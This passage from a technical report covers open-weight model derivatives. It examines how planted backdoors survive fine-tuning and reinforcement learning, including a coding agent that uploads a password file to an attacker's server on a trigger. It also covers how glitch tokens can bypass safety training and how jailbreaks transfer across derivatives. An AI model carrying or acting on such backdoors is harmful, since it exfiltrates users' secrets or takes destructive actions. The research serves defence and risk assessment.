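A length trigger is unusual because ordinary training data can contain it. Long inputs with normal answers directly contradict the backdoor, whereas clean data can't directly contradict a backdoor triggered by a rare string it never includes. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues mixed long inputs with normal answers into the poisoned training data. With 100 of these examples, a backdoor that activated above a length threshold still worked 95 per cent of the time, but the success rate of one that required an exact length fell from 97 to 78 per cent. The model saw these examples while it was learning the backdoor, so the test doesn't show how many a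 user would need to remove the backdoor later.

### Coding agents

Companies also turn open-weight models into agents. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, a coding agent that the software company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short supervised stage and large-scale reinforcement learning. They tested how the last two stages affect an inherited backdoor, using three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They planted the backdoor by training the models on pairs of examples with and without the trigger. When the trigger appeared in the code or the task description, the agent issued a command to upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server.

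Acting as the developer, they fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of an agent successfully fixing software. They then ran 150 updates of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software problems. To measure the backdoor, they gave the agent 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger and counted how often its next step was the upload command.

The backdoor worked on all 100 inputs at release. Zhan and colleagues also tested a strengthened version, for which the attacker trains the backdoored model further before release so that clean training no longer works against the backdoor. The table gives success rates in per cent.

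| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Malice in Agentland*, in which reinforcement learning on other agent tasks also left a backdoor's success rate almost unchanged.

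A simple explanation is that the reinforcement learning changed the weights much less. It used one-twentieth as many updates as the fine-tuning and a learning rate one-hundredth as high. In another test, with the trigger at the earliest point in the task, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. That test used only 100 inputs, so the increase could be chance.

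To examine why some backdoors survive, the researchers made versions of a backdoored model that differed in two properties. One was strength, based on how probable the planted command is when the trigger is present. The other was gradient compatibility:

C = g_b · g_c / ‖g_b‖

Compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor's gradient. Among versions with compatibility near zero, the weakest kept a success rate of 23 per cent after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95 per cent. At similar strength, versions with higher compatibility generally kept a higher success rate.

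These comparisons used an earlier split of the data, in which the attacker's and the developer's examples partly overlapped. With that split, the ordinary backdoor kept 40 per cent on the 7B model instead of 20, and 49 per cent on the 3B model instead of 8. The effects may therefore differ in size for an attacker who knows less about the developer's data.

For the ordinary backdoor, compatibility was negative at all three model sizes, so the formula correctly predicted that clean training would weaken it. The extra training before release made compatibility slightly positive, so clean training should have strengthened the backdoor at first. But after 3,000 updates, the backdoor with extra training worked on only 74 per cent of inputs to the 7B model, and on a smaller share for the other two. The attacker can influence only the starting point of clean training, and the gradients change as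 it proceeds.

Training for longer helped little unless the data changed. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the 7B model's rate from 20 to 17 per cent, and a further 800 lowered it to 16. Training instead on 4,871 records that the model had not seen lowered the rate to 2 per cent after 3,100 updates. This resembles the two-weight example, where training stops affecting the backdoor once the model has learned the task. However, the new records were of failed attempts to fix software, so their novelty may not fully explain the difference.

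Planting the backdoor also damaged the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters. It solved 101 of 300 standard software problems before the attack and 20 afterwards. A developer who compared the published model with the original would have seen that something was wrong.

### Backdoors that change their action

Fine-tuning can also separate a trigger from its action. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that made the agent take a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money, when it saw a trigger such as a particular city or language. They then trained the model on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, as a defender might when trying to overwrite a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

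Across 115 experiments, about 56 per cent of the original backdoors were gone after this second training, meaning that the old trigger produced the original action at most 5 per cent of the time and did not set off the new one. About 15 per cent persisted, with the trigger still producing the original action more than 15 per cent of the time. Another 10 per cent partly survived. In the remaining 19 per cent, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action, which the researchers call rerouting.

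Rerouting and erasure were the only outcomes when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model keeps its ability to recognise that type of trigger but learns a new action for it. The middle layers of a model they examined still contained traces of recognition even after they had also removed the second backdoor and the agent behaved normally on the original trigger. Someone who tests only for the original harmful action could therefore count a backdoor as removed when part of it remains.

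An attacker can make backdoors more likely to survive later training by planting several together. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in one model, later training erased only about 36 per cent of them. Most of the additional backdoors that survived were weakened or rerouted.

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Both the rerouting and part of the erasure may depend on deliberately teaching the model a new trigger and action, which users who train on clean data don't do. The experiments also used only one model and one set of simulated agent tasks.

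### What can a developer infer from fine-tuning on trusted data?

Fine-tuning a model on trusted data will probably make a simple backdoor work less often. Sometimes the backdoor almost stops working, as BadNet did in the larger models that Cui and colleagues tested. The reduction is likely to be larger when training changes all the weights, uses a higher learning rate and covers varied data, especially data that contradicts the planted behaviour. Developers have less reason to expect a large reduction from light fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

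The developer can't conclude that the backdoor has gone. Even a low success rate can be serious if an agent encounters the trigger repeatedly. In the 30B coding agent, the backdoor still had a 7 per cent chance of working each time after fine-tuning. At that rate, the chance that it works at least once in 20 independent tasks with the trigger is about 77 per cent.

Good performance on the new task isn't evidence of safety either, as the news classifier shows. Normal behaviour in testing is evidence of safety only if the tests include the trigger.

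Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor instead of removing it, even when the data is trusted, so a developer has to test the fine-tuned model as well as the original. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes language models that an attacker has trained to behave normally until somebody fine-tunes them. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data then brings out the planted behaviour. The attack worked with various datasets, lengths of training and training methods. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) studies a similar attack on image encoders.

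One developer's failure to find a backdoor in its model is also weak evidence that other derivatives of the same base are safe. Two companies can fine-tune the same backdoored model, one on data that erases the planted behaviour and the other on data that leaves it intact. If one of them finds a backdoor and traces it to the published weights, the other should assume that its model is affected until it has tested the model with the same trigger.

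## Which tokenizer faults pass to every derivative?

Errors in a tokenizer's files pass to every derivative that keeps the tokenizer, as most do. Derivatives usually also inherit the tokens that the base model never learned to use, because fine-tuning hardly changes those tokens' embeddings. The faulty behavior these tokens cause varies more between derivatives, because it also depends on layers that fine-tuning does change.

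### How untrained tokens get into a vocabulary

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller sample of text. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units. Each join adds a token to the vocabulary and a merge rule to the tokenizer. Suppose the sample consists of the word "for" ten times and the username "zorq" eight times.

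| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The sample after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + r | 18 | or | f·or, z·or·q |
| 2 | f + or | 10 | for | for, z·or·q |
| 3 | z + or | 8 | zor | for, zor·q |
| 4 | zor + q | 8 | zorq | for, zorq |

In the third step, "or" and "q" also occur together eight times, and the pair further to the left wins the tie.

The vocabulary now has a token for the username, and that token is likely to be a glitch token if the username is missing from the model's own training text. The fragment "zor" also stays in the vocabulary. It can go untrained even if the username is common, because the tokenizer always merges it into the longer token.

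Real vocabularies contain both odd tokens from single documents and leftover fragments of words. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces some odd tokens in StarCoder2, a coding model, to their source, which was possible because the model's tokenizer data is public. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeats a line of filler text, and others came from one file of Wordle solutions. The paper also reports that Llama 2's vocabulary contains "gepublic", a fragment of the Dutch word for "published".

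Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to such tokens in a 2023 blog post about OpenAI's GPT models. They named the post after one of the tokens, SolidGoldMagikarp. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an older OpenAI model answered "Distribute" when asked to repeat that string.

Under-trained tokens tend to be more common when a developer reuses somebody else's tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2 are independent models that both use GPT-2's tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo found more under-trained tokens in them than in GPT-2. They confirmed SolidGoldMagikarp as under-trained in both models but not in GPT-2. They suggest that the newer models' training data was less like the data used to train the tokenizer.

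Some faults are in the tokenizer itself and don't involve training. StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks a token for one byte value, and text containing that byte produces the end-of-document marker. In Google's Gemma, an error in the tokenizer files split up HTML tags meant to be single tokens. Google released a fix in response to Land and Bartolo's report, but anyone who copied the old files would keep the error, no matter how they changed the weights.

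### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo first search the embedding tables for under-trained tokens and use prompts only to confirm what they find. In most models, the input and output tables are separate, and the main indicator is the length of a token's input embedding, which is its vector in the input table. These vectors start small, and weight decay, a common part of training that steadily shrinks weights, pulls unused ones towards zero. An unusually short vector therefore suggests that the token rarely appeared in training.

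Other models use one matrix for both jobs, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Here the researchers start from tokens they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their rows to get a reference vector u. The indicator for token i, with row Eᵢ, is the cosine distance

C = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A value near zero means that the row points in almost the same direction as those of the unused tokens.

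The researchers then tested the 2 per cent of tokens that ranked most suspicious, leaving out those that ordinary text can't produce and those that stand for incomplete characters. They used three highly repetitive prompts that make a model almost certain to output a normal token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on all three.

A further test covered every eligible token in OLMo, a model with public training data, to check how many faulty tokens the 2 per cent limit misses. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and testing only the top 2 per cent had already found 175 of them. The indicators also closely followed how often each token appeared in OLMo's training data.

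The table shows some of their counts.

| Model | Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | 50,257 | 999 | 49 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Mistral | 32,000 | 637 | 53 |
| Rakuten 7B | Mistral, extended | 48,000 | 957 | 66 |
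| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Llama 3 70B | OpenAI's, extended | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

The GPT-NeoX tokenizer and the 20B model were trained on the same dataset, and only 10 candidates failed. OLMo uses that tokenizer with different training data and had 178 failures. Training the tokenizer and model on the same data seems to prevent most of these failures. The count for Qwen1.5 32B is probably too low, because 83 per cent of its candidates failed and many more may fall below the cut-off.

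*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) describes another method, GlitchMiner, which uses gradients to search for tokens that leave the model unusually uncertain about what comes next. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding table, so one known glitch token can help locate others.

### Same vocabulary, different glitch tokens

Models that use the same tokenizer have the same vocabulary, but models trained separately learn their own embeddings, so they can share some glitch tokens and differ on others. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same 256,000 tokens, but Gemma 2B had four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens.

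Li and colleagues compared different models' lists of glitch tokens. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token for any model that failed at least one of the three tasks. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B had only 34 per cent of their glitch tokens in common. The overlap was 65 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which share a different tokenizer.

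The overlap between the Llama 2 13B chat model and Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned Llama model, was 42 per cent. That is low for two models with a shared lineage, but developers released versions of Vicuna based on both the first Llama and Llama 2, so these two may not share a base model. The test could also explain much of the difference, because a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, and fine-tuning is likely to change that kind of failure.

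Counts from 2026 support this explanation. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same three kinds of test on the whole vocabulary of each of ten models. The table shows eight of these models, including six released in 2026.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed any test | Failed repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 11,733 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 10,049 |
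| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 23,464 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 21,740 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 248,320 | 35,261 | 18,444 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 248,320 | 31,040 | 17,377 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 16,884 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 20,444 | 12,204 |

The 8B Llama model failed on 39 per cent more tokens than the 70B model, but only 17 per cent more in the repetition test. The two Gemma models differed by 34 and 8 per cent, and the two Qwen3.6 models by 14 and 6. Repetition failures seem to depend more on the shared vocabulary, and spelling and counting failures more on the model's general ability.

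These counts are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, mainly because the tests are different. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, whereas Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B. Fan and colleagues used a single repetition prompt and found 4,743 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, while Land and Bartolo list 20 for the raw model. The newer counts are therefore not evidence that the problem has grown, but they do show that current models still fail to repeat thousands of their own tokens.

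Models that share a vocabulary can also share tokenizer faults, even if they have no weights in common. Land and Bartolo took tokens that were under-trained in open models using OpenAI's tokenizer and tried them on OpenAI's models. All the models they tested that were older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. An attacker could likewise find tokens to try on a private derivative by listing the embedding rows with small norms in the public base model, without seeing the derivative's weights.

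### Why fine-tuning rarely repairs the embedding

Fine-tuning changes a token's input embedding only if the token appears in the training text. Let E_v be the row for token v, tᵢ the token at position i, and hᵢ the vector that the model looks up there. The loss L depends on E_v only at the positions where v appears, so

∂L/∂E_v = Σ ∂L/∂hᵢ, summed over all positions i where tᵢ = v

If v never appears, the sum has no terms and the gradient is zero. More training on the same data doesn't help.

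Weight decay can still move the row, because it multiplies the row by a number slightly below one at every step. With learning rate η and decay λ, a row that gets no gradient for T steps becomes

E_v(T) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ E_v(0)

For a typical fine-tuning run with η = 10⁻⁵, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the factor is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999, so the row keeps 99.9 per cent of its length and its direction does not change. The model learns nothing about the token in pretraining either, but the row shrinks much more because pretraining uses higher learning rates for much longer. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the same λ and 100,000 steps, the formula leaves about 5 per cent of the length, which is why short rows reveal unused tokens.

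Not every developer applies weight decay to embeddings. The first version of OLMo used none, and the code behind GPT-NeoX and Pythia applies it only to weights that were active in the current step. In both cases, an unused embedding row keeps its initial values.

With LoRA, which usually leaves the table frozen, the row doesn't change even if the fine-tuning data contains the token.

Some under-trained tokens can survive much heavier training, as they did in Rakuten 7B. Its developers extended Mistral 7B's vocabulary with 16,000 tokens, mostly for Japanese, and continued pretraining. Land and Bartolo's examples of under-trained tokens in Rakuten include two that they also list for Mistral 7B and one introduced by the larger vocabulary, a fragment of the Japanese name of Waseda University. The examples don't show what share of Mistral's under-trained tokens the extra training repaired.

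### When the embedding or the behaviour does change

The output table follows a different rule, because the model assigns a probability to every token at every position. If h is the final internal vector at one position, u_v is the output row for v, and p_v is the probability of v, then for any token that isn't the correct next one

∂L/∂u_v = p_v h

This gradient is never exactly zero, so training can make a model even less likely to output a token it has never seen. Because the gradient moves each unused token's row in whatever direction makes that token less likely, these rows all drift in a similar direction, which Land and Bartolo's second indicator detects.

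With tied embeddings, the same row is also the input embedding, so fine-tuning can change how the model processes a token that never appears in the fine-tuning data. The gradient is tiny because p_v is tiny, but optimizers such as Adam rescale small gradients, so the change to the row may not be tiny. The 99.9 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to tied models such as Gemma. But the change contains no information about what the token means, so there is little reason to expect it to repair the token.

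Training text that contains the token can teach the model to use it. Under Li and colleagues' broad definition, glitch tokens made up between 1.3 and 6.7 per cent of all tokens in Alpaca, a popular fine-tuning dataset, depending on which of their seven models was tested. Many of these must be common tokens that the model merely misspells or miscounts, because tokens that a model has hardly ever seen couldn't make up several per cent of ordinary text. Truly under-trained tokens are probably much rarer in such data, except in datasets on certain subjects. A programming dataset, for instance, might contain many of the long code identifiers that were rare in a general model's training text.

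A derivative can also learn to handle a token correctly without changing the token's embedding. Fan and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters in a model's later layers on questions about its glitch tokens, paired with the right answers. The adapters switch on only when the input contains a known glitch token. They repaired 87 per cent of glitch tokens on average, but the training questions used the same wording as the test, so the adapters may have memorised some of the answers. When Tang and colleagues tried the method on other tasks, accuracy on text with glitch tokens rose from 45 to 58 per cent, so some of the improvement carried over.

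Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the later layers, which could make a derivative respond to a glitch token with different nonsense from its base, or occasionally with the right answer. A developer therefore has to test a derivative to find out which glitch tokens affect it, although the base's list is a good place to start.

### How serious are glitch tokens?

A glitch token usually produces a wrong or garbled answer. Li and colleagues sorted the failures into misspellings, refusals, unrelated completions, repetitions of the question and random characters. In the repetition task, random characters were the most common, making up 72 per cent of failures in GPT-4 and 30 per cent in the Llama 2 7B chat model. Answers to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for answers to normal tokens, so they took more computation to produce. Larger models also fail. When Fan and colleagues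 asked DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has 685 billion weights, for the length of a nine-letter string, it answered two.

Such failures can affect real work when the string is a name or a piece of code. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a single token. When they asked a model about it, the model described a game about building forts, but when they added a space after "fort", it correctly described an icon library.

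They also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them in three practical tasks: answering a question about something named after the token, copying a sentence exactly, and completing code that uses the token as an identifier. The models failed at least one task for 71 per cent of the tokens. Without scores for ordinary strings in the same tasks, it is hard to know how many of these failures the tokens caused.

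In everyday use the effect seems to be small. Across ten models, only 1.9 per cent of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained a glitch token. Tang and colleagues replaced the token with a less glitch-prone sequence in 489 cases, which changed whether the answer was correct in only seven.

The evidence on safety is more worrying but harder to interpret. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens can bypass a model's safety training, and that the effect transfers between model families and tokenizers. Editing the embeddings of those tokens reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 96 to 3 per cent. The researchers informed nine affected companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

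The GlitchPatch experiments found a much lower rate. Three models each received 1,000 harmful requests containing randomly chosen glitch tokens and gave unsafe answers to 23 per cent. An attacker could choose the most effective tokens, which may explain part of the difference between 23 and 96 per cent. The researchers didn't test the requests without the tokens, so some answers might have been unsafe anyway. But replacing the tokens with other tokens for the same text lowered the rate to 6 per cent. Since the wording hadn't changed, the way the tokenizer split the text probably caused most of the unsafe answers.

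None of this tests whether the safety effect survives fine-tuning. An unchanged embedding row makes that plausible, but refusals depend on later layers too.

### Repair without changing the weights

Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token makes the model read two familiar pieces instead, but it can also break normal tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8 27B, it fixed 37 and 41 per cent of the glitch tokens respectively but broke 10 and 6 per cent of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens rose. The tokenizer needs some glitch tokens to build normal ones. In Qwen3.8, for example, it builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the word fails the tests.

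GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules alone and acts after the tokenizer has finished. If the final sequence contains a known glitch token, the software swaps it for other tokens that spell exactly the same text. To choose the replacement, the researchers list possible splits made of normal tokens and try the most promising ones in 12 test prompts. Each split gets a score:

U = N_fix/12 − 2 × N_reg/m₊ − 0.02 × Δ/8

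Here N_fix is the number of failed prompts that the split repairs, m₊ is the number that the original token already passed, N_reg is how many of those the split breaks, and Δ is the number of tokens it adds. Suppose a glitch token passes 4 of the 12 prompts and a split with two extra tokens repairs 6 of the other 8. If the split breaks nothing, its score is 0.5 − 0.005, or 0.495. If it breaks one prompt, a penalty of 2 × 1/4 lowers the score to −0.005, and the method rejects the split because the score must be above 0.05. A split that scores high enough must also pass separate prompts not used in the scoring.

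Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85 per cent of glitch tokens, and the share of the vocabulary that failed the tests fell from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. The method never replaces normal tokens, so none got worse. The average delay was below 0.1 per cent. Some glitch tokens have no other spelling, including 5 per cent of those in Qwen3.8 27B.

In the same experiments, Fan and colleagues' adapters scored 71 per cent and direct editing of the embeddings scored 58 per cent. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which corrects unusual activations while the model runs, scored lowest, at 25 per cent. GlitchPatch's developers made these comparisons. Fan and colleagues had reported 87 per cent for their own method and 50 per cent for GlitchProber on other models and tests, so the ranking needs an independent check.

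GlitchPatch leaves the poor embedding in the weights and stores its list of replacements in the software that runs the model, so someone who downloads only the weights inherits the fault without the repair. Tang and colleagues also say that a developer must rebuild the list after fine-tuning, since a split that works in the base may not work in the derivative. Rebuilding took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 GPUs.

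## How likely are many derivatives to fail at once?

Derivatives of one base model probably fail on the same input more often than independent systems would, but published transfer rates don't show how much more often. Suppose ten companies' models each fail on 70 per cent of adversarial prompts. All ten would fail together on about 3 per cent of prompts if their failures were independent, and on 70 per cent if they failed on exactly the same prompts.

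### The chance that two derivatives fail together

Take a large number of derivatives of one base, and let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen one fails on input x. If we pick two at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The squared mean is what the joint failure rate would be if the derivatives failed independently, and the variance is how much the actual rate exceeds that. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure.

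Eckhardt and Lee published this result in 1985 to analyse a software safety technique in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a system runs them side by side. They showed that the programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. The same is true of language models, where part of the variance within a lineage comes from prompts that work on almost any chat model.

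Dividing by E[θ] gives the chance that a second derivative fails on an input that has already defeated the first:

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

The chance that all k derivatives fail together is E[θᵏ]. The table applies this formula to the ten derivatives above, with results in per cent. In every row, the average derivative fails on 70 per cent of prompts.

| How the failures are spread | Two fail together | All ten fail together |
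|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 70% chance of working on each derivative | 49 | 2.8 |
| Half the prompts have a 95% chance, half have a 45% chance | 55 | 30 |
| 70% of the prompts work on every derivative, the rest on none | 70 | 70 |

The middle row is the most realistic of the three, and its probability that all ten derivatives fail is more than ten times the probability if failures were independent. Nearly all of that probability comes from the stronger half of the prompts, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60 and 0.45¹⁰ is close to zero.

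Knowing how often pairs fail together would help, but it wouldn't determine how often all ten do. Suppose 41 per cent of prompts work on every derivative and the others have a 49 per cent chance on each. The average rate is again 70 per cent and the pair rate is 55 per cent, but all ten fail together on 41 per cent of prompts. Now suppose 11 per cent of prompts work on no derivative and the others have a 79 per cent chance on each. The average and the pair rate are the same, but all ten fail together on only 8 per cent of prompts.

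### What the transfer studies leave open

The transfer studies described earlier report a success rate for each derivative, or an average over several. To work out how often derivatives fail together, one also needs to know how many of them each prompt worked on.

In Tan and colleagues' GCG experiment on Llama 2 7B, 45 of 100 prompts worked on the base model, and an average of 24 of those also worked on each of the five fine-tunes. This average doesn't determine how many prompts worked on all five. The number would be about two if the prompts carried over to each fine-tune independently, and about 24 if the same prompts carried over every time. It could even be zero, because each fine-tune could resist a different part of the set.

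Their guided search had much higher transfer rates but is less useful for estimating how likely many derivatives are to fail at once. It built the prompts for each target using the other four fine-tunes, so the results don't show how one fixed set of prompts would do on all five. Fei and colleagues tested only one derivative of each mixture-of-experts model. Angell and colleagues gave the same prompts to 20 chat models, but most come from separately trained bases, and the published statistic compares only two models at a time.

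The missing figure would be cheap to report. If K derivatives receive the same prompt and it works on s of them, an unbiased estimate of θ² for that prompt is

s(s − 1) / (K(K − 1))

If a prompt works on four of five fine-tunes, the chance that it works on both of two picked at random is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. The average of this value over all prompts estimates E[θ²], where θ is the probability that a given prompt works on a derivative. Any experiment that runs one set of prompts on several derivatives already records how many derivatives each prompt works on. Publishing those counts would also allow estimates for three or more derivatives at once.

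The formula also averages over prompts, whereas an attacker can pick the best ones. In the middle row of the table, a prompt chosen at random works on 70 per cent of derivatives. If the attacker keeps only prompts that worked on three public derivatives, about 90 per cent of those kept come from the stronger half, and they work on 90 per cent of other derivatives on average. In the first row, the same screening doesn't help, because all the prompts are equally strong. An attacker therefore learns more from testing on public models when failures coincide more.

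### When the derivatives have different bases

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the argument to programs developed by different methods. For derivatives of two bases, A and B, it gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Derivatives of base models A and B will fail together less often than independent systems would if the prompts that work best on A's derivatives are weak against B's. Prompts that work on most chat models raise the covariance. GCG prompts should add much less to it because they lose most of their effect on models from another base.

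How often two deployed systems fail together therefore depends on how many systems use each base. Let s_b be the share of deployed systems built on base b. Two systems chosen at random have the same base with probability

H = Σ s_b²

Economists call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H) and use it to measure how concentrated a market is. Suppose any two systems fail together on 30 per cent of prompts if they share a base and on 5 per cent if they don't. With fifty equally popular bases, H is 0.02, and two systems picked at random fail together on an average of 5.5 per cent of prompts. If one base has half of all systems and fifty others have 1 per cent each, H is about 0.26 and the average rises to 11.4 per cent.

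The average over pairs is a poor guide to the worst event. A flaw confined to one base can affect at most the share s_b of all systems, which is 2 per cent in the first case and up to 50 per cent in the second. Such concentration may or may not be harmful on balance, since a popular base may also get more testing.

### How concentrated are the bases?

Most of the available counts come from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, which published a report on 14 August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The table's download figures for Google and Meta come from the Fortune article. Its Qwen figures come from the Hugging Face report, as cited by Constellation Research, an analyst firm, and *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. Meta's number of derivatives is calculated from the report's statement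 that Qwen has 2.6 times as many.

| Developer of the base | Derivatives on Hugging Face | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 151,448 | about 2,045 million |
| Google | 82,506 | 418 million |
| Meta | about 58,000 | 227 million |

Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports more than 113,000 models based on Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives, about twice the number on Hugging Face. Its figure may include models on other sites, such as its own ModelScope.

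Many of these repositories have hardly any users. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* therefore counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, and Qwen's share of those also grew throughout 2025.

However, Qwen is a family of models, and its derivatives don't all share one set of weights. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, so each has about 330 derivatives on average. The derivatives are surely spread unevenly, and some of the models are versions of one another. Even so, a flaw that arose in one model's weights would reach only part of the 151,448 derivatives. A fault in a tokenizer that several Qwen models share could reach many more.

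*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* gives a rough idea of how concentrated fine-tunes are among individual parent models. Its 2025 snapshot contains 191,072 recorded links from a model to its fine-tune, and 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same direct parent. If each link leads to a different fine-tune, there are about 18.3 billion possible pairs, so two fine-tunes chosen at random have the same direct parent about 0.66 per cent of the time. The probability would be the same if the fine-tunes were divided equally among 152 parents.

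The chance of sharing a more distant ancestor is higher, since some chains in the data are nearly 40 generations long. The calculation also treats all kinds of model alike, though the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Fine-tunes of language models may be more concentrated than models across the whole site.

### Why repository counts are a poor measure of use

None of these numbers measures s_b, the share of deployed systems built on each base. Anywhere from zero to several million people can depend on one repository. Cursor's coding agent, Composer 2, counts as one derivative however many programmers use it, and a company's fine-tuned model may not be counted at all if its weights are private.

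Records of which model each one was derived from are also incomplete. Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent, but *modelDNA* notes that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. An earlier study cited in that paper found that more than 60 per cent of models on the site name no parent. Some of those are original models, and others are derivatives whose makers left the field empty.

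Download counts are only a rough measure of use because Hugging Face counts requests for certain files. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, a Spanish-language news article, reports that one user or automated test can generate many requests, and that some file formats lead to double counting. The counts can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and serve it to all its customers.

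*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful figures, based on Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. By this count, 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads in five years. Hugging Face's public counter shows nearly as many for Qwen alone in part of 2026. Use has certainly grown, but much of the difference is probably due to the counting method.

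Even the cleaned data included downloads that didn't reflect use. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, automatically downloads OPT-125M, an old Meta model, whenever its developers test a change. To reduce such effects, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads of models less than a year old in their main results. This also excludes real use of older models, which matters here because a derivative can stay in service long after its base is no longer popular.

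With this filter, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as individuals and online communities published more models. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14 per cent of recent downloads.

The developer's name on a download can also hide the base model. Between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of any account, at 16.4 per cent. It mostly republishes other developers' models in compressed (quantized) form. Together with two similar groups, it had over 22 per cent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues reassign such downloads to the original developer in some of their charts. This is the better way to count them when the flaw is in the weights, because quantization barely reduced the transfer of guided prompts in Tan and colleagues'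 tests.

The totals also cover more than language models. In the researchers' detailed sample, models that generate text had 22 per cent of downloads, and models that turn text into vectors for search or classification had 33 per cent. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights, far fewer than most of the chat models in the transfer experiments. Longpre and colleagues recommend using the data to study trends and relative popularity, and advise against using it to measure exact levels of concentration.

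### Flagged models and their descendants

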